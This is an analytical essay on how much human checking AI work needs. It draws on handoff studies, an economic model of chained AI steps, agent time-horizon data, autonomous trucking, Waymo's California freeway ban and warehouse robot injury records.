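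Wickens and Onnasch's team replied that the nuclear experiment hadn't properly tested the lumberjack effect. The fault was in a valve that wouldn't close, while the automated procedure helping the crews kept working. The researchers tested situation awareness by asking which measurements were important, not what their current values were. The eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference, and the experiment didn't measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings of how far they had lost touch with the process did fit the lumberjack effect. But Wickens and colleagues agreed that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings and called its relevance to such work an open question.

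In a separate experiment on nuclear procedures, Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions and found that more automation improved performance and reduced mental workload, but also reduced situation awareness.

The objection about the valve matters most for AI in the middle of a job, because a reviewer has to notice when the AI itself is wrong, and the nuclear crews never had to do that with their automation. Their results are better evidence that people can handle other problems while the automation is working. The lumberjack effect is plausible for AI work, but experiments on students can't establish its size, and eight crews coping with a stuck valve isn't enough reason to dismiss it.

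### Can better handoffs solve the problem?

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift, and have shown that handoffs can be made safer. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied nine hospitals in the United States and Canada that trained junior doctors on children's wards to use a method called I-PASS. The doctor going off duty says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor coming on duty then repeats the main points back.

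These steps address most of the losses described above. The summary provides context, the list sets out what the next doctor must do, and the plan for what might go wrong gives the first doctor a place to express doubts. Repeating the main points back lets both doctors catch a misunderstanding before they part.

The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm from medical care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

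The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual, so other safety improvements over the same period could have caused part of the fall. Harm that doctors couldn't have prevented stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that patients had become easier to treat. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation and feedback, so the results can't show how much the I-PASS format achieved by itself.

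I-PASS is good evidence that handoffs don't have to lose important information. It is weaker evidence about AI, because both people in each handoff were doctors, and the one leaving could answer questions and knew what they were unsure about. An AI system could fill in every heading of a similar form without identifying its real weak points. Repeating the task back seems easier to transfer to AI. An agent could restate its understanding of the task before starting, and the person could correct it, but that would only help if the person spotted what was missing.

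### Live processes and finished work

The operators Bainbridge described had to supervise a process that kept running while they thought. Someone who reviews finished work usually has more time. A .NET maintainer can leave a pull request open overnight, run more tests or ask a colleague while the existing software stays unchanged. Bainbridge concluded that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they aren't under time pressure.

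Some of her argument therefore doesn't apply to a reviewer, who doesn't have to watch a screen for hours in case something happens or stabilise a plant within minutes. A reviewer can also check decisions that a computer made too quickly for anyone to follow at the time.

Other parts of her argument still apply. The reviewer didn't do the work, may not know the reasons behind it and may be out of practice. Extra time won't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error. Reviewers may not have that time anyway when one person with a phone can create hours of reviewing for a team, as Toub did. Taking as long as they need uses up some of the time that AI saved, but if they hurry, they lose their main advantage over Bainbridge's operators.

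The same kind of AI system can produce finished work in one job and run a live process in another. The important difference is whether the result can safely wait for a person. A proposed code change can wait, even if a stuck agent hands it back half-finished, but a truck moving on a highway can't wait in the same way, and an emergency patient's X-ray can't wait long. If a coding agent directly changes a working database, its reviewer is worse off than Bainbridge's operators in one respect, because the damage may be done before anyone looks.

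## The case for longer automated stretches with fewer handoffs

If handoffs harm the work, one answer is to have fewer of them. The third camp wants AI to work for longer before anyone checks it, even through steps that people do better. Companies that want driverless trucks to run door to door favor this approach. Some AI work already looks similar. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic describes its model Claude diagnosing a broken pipeline, repairing it and testing it before asking an engineer for a single decision, whether to deploy the fix.

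The most precise argument for working this way comes from economics and concerns cost rather than safety. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Mert Demirer, John Horton, Nicole Immorlica, Brendan Lucier and Peyman Shahidi model a firm that must complete a fixed sequence of steps and wants to use as little human time as possible.

### What an AI chain costs

The firm can handle each step in one of three ways. In a *manual* step, a person does the work without AI. In an *augmented* step, AI does the work and a person checks it. In an *automated* step, AI does the work and the output goes unchecked into another AI step. A person always checks the last step of an AI chain, so only the earlier steps can be automated.

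A data scientist might have to define a business question, find the data, build an analysis, draft a report and present the findings. The firm could give AI the three middle steps and have the data scientist check only the report. Finding the data and building the analysis would then be automated, and drafting the report would be augmented.

AI sometimes fails, and the person then has to ask again and check again. If an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, it takes 1/*q* attempts on average to get a good result. A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its cost is:

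*expected human time = time to prompt the AI and check the last step once ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)*

Adding a step to the chain doesn't increase the numerator of this fraction, because the person still checks one output however many steps came before it. The only drawback of a longer chain is that it is less likely to succeed, so it needs more attempts.

### Why AI may get a step that people do better

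Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three unnamed steps, which could be gathering data, analysing it and writing a report.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Analysis | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Report | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step goes to whoever does it more cheaply, a person gathers and analyses the data and AI writes the report, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If AI does all three steps and a person checks only the report, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2565, or about one time in four. Each attempt costs 4, so the expected cost is 4 ÷ 0.2565 = 15.6.

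Most of the saving comes from having AI gather the data. AI does this reliably, but checking its work separately takes as long as gathering the data by hand. Inside a chain, nobody checks it separately. AI also does the analysis because that step falls between gathering the data and writing the report. If a person did the analysis, the chain would break and someone would have to check the gathered data first. Without the gathering step, a person would do the analysis, because chaining only the analysis and the report comes to 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing the analysis by hand and giving AI the report.

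To avoid stopping for a handoff, the firm gives AI a step that it fails 70% of the time. This is sensible as long as a failure only means trying again.

The switch to a chain can also be sudden. In a two-step version of the example, the firm leaves the hard step to a person while AI gradually improves, then gives it to AI when general AI quality passes a threshold, even though AI still succeeds at that step only a little over 40% of the time. An organisation following this logic could remove a person from a step after a small improvement in AI, well before AI was good at it.

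### Why scattered steps yield little

In the chain model, the work saved depends on the order of the steps in a job as well as how many of them AI can do, so an organisation that gives AI half the steps may not save about half the work.

Suppose a job has two hard steps like the analysis above and two easier ones. An easier step takes 8 units of time by hand and 6 to check, and AI gets it right 70% of the time. Giving AI a single easier step takes 6 ÷ 0.7, or 8.6 units, so doing it by hand is faster. If easier and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 28 units. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, which takes 6 ÷ 0.49, or 12.2 units, instead of 16 by hand. The whole job then takes 24.2 units, with the same steps in a different order.

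This is a valid objection to dividing work by lists of who does what better, and it is more precise than the one Dekker and Woods made. A step's place in the job can matter as much as its difficulty, which suggests that an organisation could gain by reordering a job before automating it.

The model also includes the time lost when one person hands work to another. Demirer and colleagues expect this loss to be small at natural breaks, such as a finished design, and large partway through a piece of work. They don't include the information a handoff may lose or the errors it may introduce. They also don't predict that AI will reduce the number of handoffs between people. AI can make it easier for one person to hold a broad job, but it can also make handoffs quicker by summarising what has been done, which favours narrower jobs.

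Economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have a related theory, also from 2026. Both theories build on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, in which one badly done step can ruin the whole product. The model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's theory, firms also automate several tasks at a time, but the reason is that people move their time from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If some of that time went into more careful review, a long automated stretch could become safer. In the chain model, the time saved only lowers the firm's costs.

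### Do people use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues tested their predictions on two collections of workflows. The first came from O*NET, the standard US database of occupations, which lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had the language model GPT-5-mini put them in order. The second came from the American Productivity & Quality Center and contained 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, already in the order practitioners had recorded.

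The researchers counted a task as one AI could do if human raters judged that a language model would at least halve the time needed. They used Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks, to identify the tasks people actually gave to AI. They then gave each step in the business processes both labels from the most similar O*NET task, a rough method that marked only 4% of the steps as done by AI.

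AI-executed steps clustered together. Unbroken runs of them averaged 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, longer than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random. In O*NET, a task was also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be given to AI if the task immediately before or after it was too, after allowing for differences between types of occupation or types of work. Whether a task two places away was given to AI made no significant difference.

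To test the prediction about scattered steps, the researchers counted how many separate tasks would remain if AI took every step it could, and divided by the number of steps. A five-step job with two adjacent AI-suited steps scores 4/5, and one with the same two steps apart scores 5/5. Among business processes with the same share of AI-suited steps, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with AI use 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. The researchers found no clear effect in O*NET, perhaps because a language model had guessed the order of the tasks.

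These results fit the theory, but they are associations, and the average run was 1.45 steps, so long chains were rare. We also can't tell from the data whether anyone checked the work between two neighbouring AI steps. Someone who asks Claude for an analysis, corrects it and then asks for a report would look the same as someone who checks only the report. The tests provide some evidence about where organisations use AI, but we can't judge from them whether longer chains are safe because none of them measured errors.

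### When the reviewer misses errors

The cost formula assumes the reviewer never accepts a faulty result. The calculations below extend the formula by relaxing that assumption, and they don't come from Demirer and colleagues.

Suppose the reviewer accepts every good result and also a share *m* of the faulty ones, which is the miss rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

*faulty share of accepted work = (1 − p)m ÷ (p + (1 − p)m)*

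In the three-step example, *p* is 0.2565. If the reviewer misses 10% of faulty reports, about 22% of accepted reports are faulty. The expected time for the chain falls from 15.6 to 12.1 because the reviewer sends less work back, so a firm that measured only time would think the careless reviewer was more efficient. If a person gathers and analyses the data without error and AI only writes the report, *p* is 0.9 and, at the same miss rate, 1.1% of accepted reports are faulty.

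The chain produces more errors because AI does the analysis, at which it succeeds only 30% of the time. If that rate rose to 90%, only about 3% of accepted reports would be faulty. The number of handoffs doesn't explain the extra errors, because both arrangements have two, one when the person instructs the AI and one when the result comes back.

Would it help to stop and check the analysis as well? That depends on what the final reviewer can see.

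| Arrangement, with a miss rate of 10% | Expected human time | Faulty share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|
| Person gathers and analyses, AI writes the report | 35.4 | 1.1% |
| AI does everything, one check at the end | 12.1 | 22% |
| Extra check after the analysis, final check covers only the report step | 14.2 | 21% |
| Extra check after the analysis, final check covers everything | 18.5 | 4% |

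An extra check helps little if each reviewer looks only at the latest step, because the next reviewer won't catch an error that the analysis check missed. It helps much more if the final reviewer has an independent chance of catching the same error and can send the whole job back. Even then, the arrangement takes about half as much human time as the one in which a person does the first two steps.

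The case for fewer stops gets stronger as AI becomes more reliable. If a job has 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, one check at the end with a 10% miss rate leaves 2.2% of accepted work faulty. A check after every step, each covering only that step, leaves 2.0% but takes about 17 times as much checking. A second independent check of the finished work would reduce the 2.2% to about 0.2%. Reviewers with limited time may therefore do better to check the finished work twice than to check every step once.

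But this assumes that the reviewer is just as likely to catch an error in a long job as in a short one. Demirer and colleagues treat a report as equally quick to check whether AI did only the writing or the analysis too. Reading the report may take the same time either way, but checking whether the analysis is right requires looking at the analysis itself. They do discuss adding a little checking time for each extra step, and the case for chains still holds if that time is short enough. If the firm doesn't allow the extra time, the reviewer will probably miss a larger share of errors.

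The reviewer may also lack the necessary skill. In the model, nobody needs any skill for the automated steps, so the firm can save money by hiring someone who knows only how to check the last one. Bainbridge and Kottler would expect that person to miss more errors, so the hire that saves on wages could also let through more faulty reports. The 10% miss rate used here is only an illustration, and real rates have to come from studies of reviewers.

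### Failures that repeat or spread

Demirer and colleagues also assume that steps fail independently. When the steps in one job tend to succeed or fail together, the formula can underestimate how often the whole chain succeeds.

Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. A success rate of 26% could mean that AI has a 26% chance on every attempt at every job, or that it always succeeds on 26% of jobs and never on the others. In the second case, asking again is useless. If the firm kept asking until the reviewer accepted a result, the reviewer would eventually accept a faulty one for every job that AI couldn't do, and 74% of accepted work would be faulty. In practice a person would give up and do the job by hand, so the firm would still need someone who knows how to do it.

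One error can also spread to later work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. It revised another 14 the same day. An early check is worth more when a lot of later work depends on the answer, and the 20-step calculation doesn't account for this.

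Long automated stretches are easiest to defend where a computer can check the result completely, as it can with a formal proof. How often a reviewer misses errors then matters much less. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, but they don't have to follow every step.

### How long a chain can AI sustain?

Most of the evidence on long tasks comes from work that is easy to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon on METR's largely software tasks was about an hour in March 2025, and it has been doubling about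 every 3.6 months.

A chain of automated steps that fails half the time is useful only with a very good reviewer. Suppose a model has a 27-hour horizon, meaning it completes tasks of that length half the time, and failures are equally likely in every hour of work. It would then complete a four-hour task about 90% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. An organisation that wants to make few checks needs to know the task length at which AI almost always succeeds, which may be far shorter than the 50% horizon.

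The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but longer tasks got steadily harder with length. Extending a chain from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much bigger step than extending it from three minutes to 30.

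Models did worse when METR's tasks called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Supporters of the sandwich would keep such steps for people, but a firm minimising its costs might still include them in an automated chain if the steps around them were reliable enough.

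Agents do less well on real work inside AI companies than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The company's researchers also changed what they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the improvement.

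Success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If a chain needed one task of each type and failures were independent, it would succeed only about 20% of the time. An average success rate across all research tasks would therefore be a poor guide to where a chain should stop.

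People also intervened in work that counted as successful. In an earlier OpenAI report, from September, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to The Rundown AI. The .NET maintainers often stepped in too. So some long automated stretches may have been several shorter ones with a person in between.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal figures with forecasts based on METR's. Its ratios imply that AI completes 80% of real tasks only when they are no longer than about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These are a commentator's estimates, and some real assignments may be impossible for anyone to complete. Still, if failures simply built up with time, a 46% success rate at around three hours would imply 80% at about 50 minutes. The much shorter estimates suggest that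 agents also fail at short tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

Tests on very easy questions show something similar. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

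The same five models reached 100% when given four tries. Asking again works well on questions like these, as the chain formula requires, but only if someone notices that the first answer was wrong, and nobody checks answers in the middle of a chain. If each of 20 easy steps had a 97% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed only 54% of the time.

That figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary easy work, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The questions also had to be answerable in a single turn, without the tools an agent could use to check its work. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. A chain that works only with text or code should therefore be more reliable than one that also has to read images.

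## Freight: is the highway really the routine part?

Trucking is one of the clearest cases of giving automation the middle of a job, even though a driverless truck depends on visual perception for its whole journey and can't retry after a mistake as a coding agent can. Developers disagree about whether to automate only the highway or the whole door-to-door trip. Both sides regard the highway as the easier part to automate, so they argue mostly about money and punctuality. Recent trouble with driverless cars on California's freeways is a reason to doubt that the highway is also the safer part.

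### How hub-to-hub trucking works

Heavy Duty Trucking's *Uber Outlines Autonomous-Truck Hub-to-Hub Freight Model* (2022) describes the usual plan. If we add the inspection a truck needs before it sets off, there are five steps:

1. A local driver collects a loaded trailer from the sender and takes it to a transfer hub, a yard near the highway.
2. Workers at the hub couple the trailer to an automated tractor and inspect the truck.
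3. The automated truck drives along the highway to a second hub.
4. Workers there move the trailer to an ordinary tractor.
5. Another local driver takes it to the customer.

The hub's workers have to inspect the truck thoroughly, because no driver will be aboard to hear a loose coupling or feel a tyre going soft. If they miss a fault, the truck may travel hundreds of miles with it.

Uber Freight, which matches loads with trucks, promoted this model in 2022. In *Our new report examines the future of autonomous trucking*, the company estimated that automated trucks could take over 25 billion miles of long-distance freight on US interstates. It expected the model to make financial sense for everyone involved on 80% of routes if the highway leg cost $1 a mile, and on 40% if it cost $2. Those costs included running the hubs but not the local driving at each end. The company also assumed that local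 trips would cost $76 less, because drivers could drop one trailer and hook up another without waiting for anyone to load it.

Uber Freight had a commercial interest in these numbers because it was a partner of two developers of automated trucks, Waymo and Aurora, and hoped to supply both the loads and the human drivers for the local legs. Its estimates also show only where the model might make money and don't cover accidents.

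Aurora has since set a target price of more than $2 a mile when it runs the truck itself, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. If a carrier buys and runs the truck and subscribes only to the automated driver, the target is more than $0.85. Uber Freight expected hub-to-hub trucking to work on fewer than half of routes at $2 a mile, though a price isn't the same as a cost, and freight rates have moved since 2022.

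Sasko Cuklev of Volvo Autonomous Solutions gives the clearest operational reason for the split. He told FleetOwner that hubs let Volvo "move the complexity" of the first and last stretches away from the automated truck. Local drivers still have to deal with that complexity. Volvo also has to build terminals, monitor the trucks and arrange roadside help, and Cuklev says a customer who got only the truck couldn't do much with it.

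### The case for driving door to door

Lior Ron founded Uber Freight and was running it when it promoted hubs. He is now chief operating officer of Waabi, which is developing self-driving trucks to travel from the sender's dock to the receiver's. In FreightWaves' *Beyond the highway*, Ron calls highway-only driving "an okay start" but a trap for anyone who wants to build a large business on it. His change of mind may reflect better technology, though he had a commercial interest in both positions.

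His first objection is that the local legs cost "$200 to $300 on both sides", which he says customers won't pay. He could mean that amount at each end or for both together. Either way, the charge doesn't depend on how far the truck goes, so it matters most on short routes.

| Highway leg | Extra cost per highway mile if $200–$300 covers both ends | If each end costs $200–$300 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 miles (roughly Dallas to Houston) | $0.83–$1.25 | $1.67–$2.50 |
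| 600 miles (roughly Fort Worth to El Paso) | $0.33–$0.50 | $0.67–$1.00 |
| 1,200 miles | $0.17–$0.25 | $0.33–$0.50 |

On the shortest route, the local legs could cost as much as Aurora's entire full-service price. Volvo chose the two Texas routes in the table for its first US services, and Cuklev admitted that they were "almost too short" to make business sense. He and Ron disagree about the future of hubs, but they seem to agree that the costs are hard to justify on short routes.

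Ron's second objection is about punctuality. A hub-to-hub delivery has three legs, and at least two other carriers may have to handle the local ones. Some big retailers fine carriers that arrive before or after a set window. Suppose each leg is on time 97% of the time, delays are independent, and a delay on any leg makes the delivery late. Then the delivery is on time about 91% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). To reach 97% overall, each leg would have to be on time 99% of the time.

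That calculation slightly understates how reliable hubs can be. A schedule with some slack would absorb small delays, and a trailer that reaches the second hub early can wait there until the customer's delivery window opens. A driverless truck also doesn't have to stop when a human driver would reach the legal limit on working hours. But waiting takes time and yard space, so the extra reliability costs the carrier money.

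Ron expects only 5% to 15% of the future network to run between hubs, but his company's product depends on that forecast being right. His argument is also about cost and lateness, so it gives no evidence that trailer swaps cause accidents. Going door to door removes the swaps, but the automated truck then has to drive through the side streets that hubs were meant to let it avoid. Like the firm in the chain model, Waabi would be giving automation a harder step to avoid a stop. However, a failure on a side street could injure someone, while a failure in the model only wastes time.

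### Where the developers stand

Waabi hadn't yet removed the driver when Ron gave the interview. He wanted to wait until Volvo approved a truck with backup brakes, steering, computers and sensors. Volvo will also be the first fleet to use Waabi's system, even though Cuklev calls long hauls between hubs "the holy grail of autonomous". In October 2026, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas.

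According to the same report, the founder of Kodiak, another developer, puts highway work first. This may make the company's safety case easier to complete. A safety case is a body of evidence that a system can operate safely in a defined environment, and a narrower environment leaves fewer claims to prove. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company considered 93% of its long-haul safety case materially complete at the end of August, up from 84% in February. Kodiak planned to finish the case and launch a driverless long-haul service by the end of the year.

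The 93% is Kodiak's own measure of paperwork and testing, so it doesn't mean the truck is 93% safe. The last few claims could be the hardest to support. Kodiak already had 35 trucks running with nobody in the cab in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. These trucks use the same core system, but Kodiak still needs separate evidence for long-haul highways, as the argument for tested operating conditions would require.

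Aurora is further along with driverless highway freight. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) put its total at 440,000 autonomous miles by June. Aurora has a preliminary agreement with the carrier Hirschbach for 500 trucks in 2027 and 2028, and planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that the manufacturer Roush aimed to be building Aurora trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by then.

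Those orders show that carriers expect the trucks to be useful. They tell us less about safety, because serious truck crashes are rare. Uber Freight put deaths in US crashes involving large trucks at about 5,000 a year. Large trucks drive roughly 300 billion miles a year in the country, so there is about one death for every 60 million miles. If Aurora had driven its 440,000 miles without a single death, we could be 95% confident only that its rate was below one in about 147,000 miles. (This uses a standard rule of thumb, which divides the distance by three when nothing has happened.)

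Showing with the same confidence that driverless trucks match the human death rate would take about 180 million miles without a death. Two hundred trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, would need four and a half years. Until then, developers have to rely on simulations, test tracks, data on less serious incidents, and the record of driverless cars, which have driven far more miles.

### Driverless cars in freeway construction zones

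In August 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued its first permits for testing heavy automated trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak. A safety driver has to stay behind the wheel. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the trucks can't test on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less unless they are on a direct route between destinations. The rule fits the usual view that highways suit automation better than small streets.

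Three months later, the same department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep driving in the city. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, Associated Press, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) adds that workers were clearing crash debris from the road ahead.

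The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard". The order took effect on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the construction zone. It was still providing more than half a million trips a week on city streets.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's account to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists 13 earlier times its cars entered freeway work zones. Six were in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

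Waymo updated the software to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Freeway service resumed on 25 June. The November incidents happened after this, so Waymo had evidently overestimated how well the changes would work.

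These cases show a problem with the argument for keeping AI within tested conditions. Operating conditions on the same freeway can change within an hour, as when a lane is closed and workers are on foot, and a developer can't tell from a map which conditions a car will meet. Waymo's testing wasn't enough, even though it included freeways and closures.

The entries also came in groups. Of the 16 cars involved in the recall and the November closure, 15 made the mistake on the same day as at least one other. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they reach the same cones, so one unusual night on a highway could endanger one truck after another. But someone who sees the first truck go wrong may be able to stop the rest.

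Supporters of hub-to-hub trucking can reasonably reply that a company can often anticipate problems. The Phoenix closures were planned, and Waymo's remedy included better ways to identify such closures beforehand. A dispatcher could hold a trailer at the hub until the road reopened, or give that trip to a human driver. The company would then be dividing the work by case as well as by stage. But a dispatcher can't foresee a crash, and so can't plan around the kind of traffic stop that happened on 6 November.

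After a failure, a company can restrict where and when its cars drive, as another recall shows. In April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater and slowed down but didn't stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's temporary remedy, which used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that might flood.

Waymo carries passengers in cars, and truck developers use other software, so we can't use its record to estimate how often trucks will do the same thing. Some of its freeway trouble may also come from inexperience, because it had been offering public freeway rides only since late 2025, after much longer experience in cities. That is hardly reassuring for trucks, though, because their developers have driven far fewer miles without a person aboard.

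### Rare failures at high speed

When people call highway driving routine, they usually mean that unusual things seldom happen there. There are no pedestrians crossing and few sharp turns, and everyone in a lane is going the same way. But the risk also depends on how much harm follows when something unusual does happen, and speed makes a large difference to that:

*stopping distance = speed × delay before braking + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)*

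A loaded truck that starts braking after one second and then slows by 4 metres per second every second needs about 27 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 135 metres from 65 mph. At the higher speed it also has nearly seven times as much energy to lose. If the truck recognises a lane closed for workers 80 metres ahead, it can stop easily at 25 mph on a city street, but at 65 mph on a highway it would still be moving when it reached them.

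If dangerous surprises happen a third as often per mile on highways as on local roads but do five times as much harm, each highway mile carries about 1.7 times the risk of a local one, even though highway driving is more routine. A long haul also has many more highway miles than local ones. On a trip with 600 highway miles and 30 local miles, the highway accounts for most of the total risk unless a local mile is at least 20 times as dangerous as a highway mile.

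So even if hubs cause some new accidents, the highway leg could matter more to the safety of the whole trip. If AI drives the highway slightly better or worse than people do, that difference could outweigh an opposite change in safety in the yards. The critics' worry about handoffs is still reasonable, but in trucking the middle is risky too.

The driver also does things on the highway that aren't driving. US rules have long required the driver of a truck stopped on the road to put out warning triangles or similar devices within ten minutes. On a divided highway, one goes about 200 feet behind the truck. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this, so developers have proposed flashing lights on the cab instead.

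Lights could work well, since they come on at once and spare a person from walking along the edge of a busy road. But they are at the truck, while a triangle 200 feet back gives someone approaching at 65 mph about two extra seconds of warning if the truck is hard to see. Tests on real roads are needed to show which works better. More generally, a list of the steps in "driving the highway" could easily leave out setting up triangles, because drivers have always done it without anyone treating it as a separate step. Developers found this job because there was a rule about it, but they could miss jobs that may have no rule, such as noticing a shifting load or a strange smell from the brakes.

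### What crash figures leave out

The best evidence on driverless cars is encouraging. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company's own analysis found 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries.

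Those figures are averages over different kinds of road, and most of the miles probably come from slower ones, since public freeway rides began so recently. A good average is therefore compatible with either a poor or an excellent record on freeways. To settle whether the highway suits automation better, Waymo or its regulators would have to publish crashes and miles separately for freeways and other roads, along with the same figures for human drivers.

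Near misses also matter. Nobody was hurt in the incidents that led to the freeway ban, so a comparison of injury crashes would leave them all out. The regulator acted because of how dangerous the behaviour was, and it made sense not to wait for an injury.

The gaps are larger for trucks. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems, but most don't disclose their mileage, so nobody can work out their crash rates. The insurance institute also had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes, some because they happened off public roads. Transfer hubs are usually on private land, so a study with the same filter would leave out a tractor crushing a worker's hand there during a trailer swap or hitting someone while reversing.

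This makes it hard to test whether hubs move accidents from the highway to the handoffs. Aurora's mileage and Kodiak's safety case don't show this either. A fair test would compare the whole trip, including the local legs, both yards and any roadside breakdown, with an ordinary trip over the same distance. For the yards, employers' injury records would be a better source than crash reports, and researchers have already used such records to study another part of the freight business.

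### What happened when robots did the carrying

In many of Amazon's warehouses, robots have taken over the walking and carrying. They bring shelves of goods to workers, who pick out the items customers ordered by hand. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes a study of the results by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, who used annual injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020.

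Robots were associated with a 40% lower rate of severe injuries, those that made someone miss days of work, but a 77% higher rate of injuries that didn't require time off. Suppose a warehouse had four of each per 100 workers before the robots came. Afterwards it would have 2.4 severe injuries and 7.1 minor ones, so the total would rise from 8 to 9.5. With these percentages, the total would fall only if severe injuries had been almost twice as common as minor ones.

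Whether that makes the warehouse safer depends on how much worse a severe injury is than a minor one. Most people would accept several bruises to avoid a broken leg. But a sore shoulder that never keeps someone home from work can still become a lasting problem, and annual injury counts don't measure that well.

Simpler comparisons seem to contradict the study. OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a rate of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at its other sites. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal, which Engadget summarised, found a gap of about 50% from 2016 to 2019.

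The disagreement may come partly from definitions. In the study by Burtch and colleagues, an injury is minor if the worker moves to lighter duties without missing a day, but another count might class it as serious. Robotic warehouses may also differ from others in size, products or local staffing, and in a raw comparison the effects of those differences would be attributed to the robots. The study's estimates therefore deserve more weight than a raw comparison, but they are still associations from a single company.

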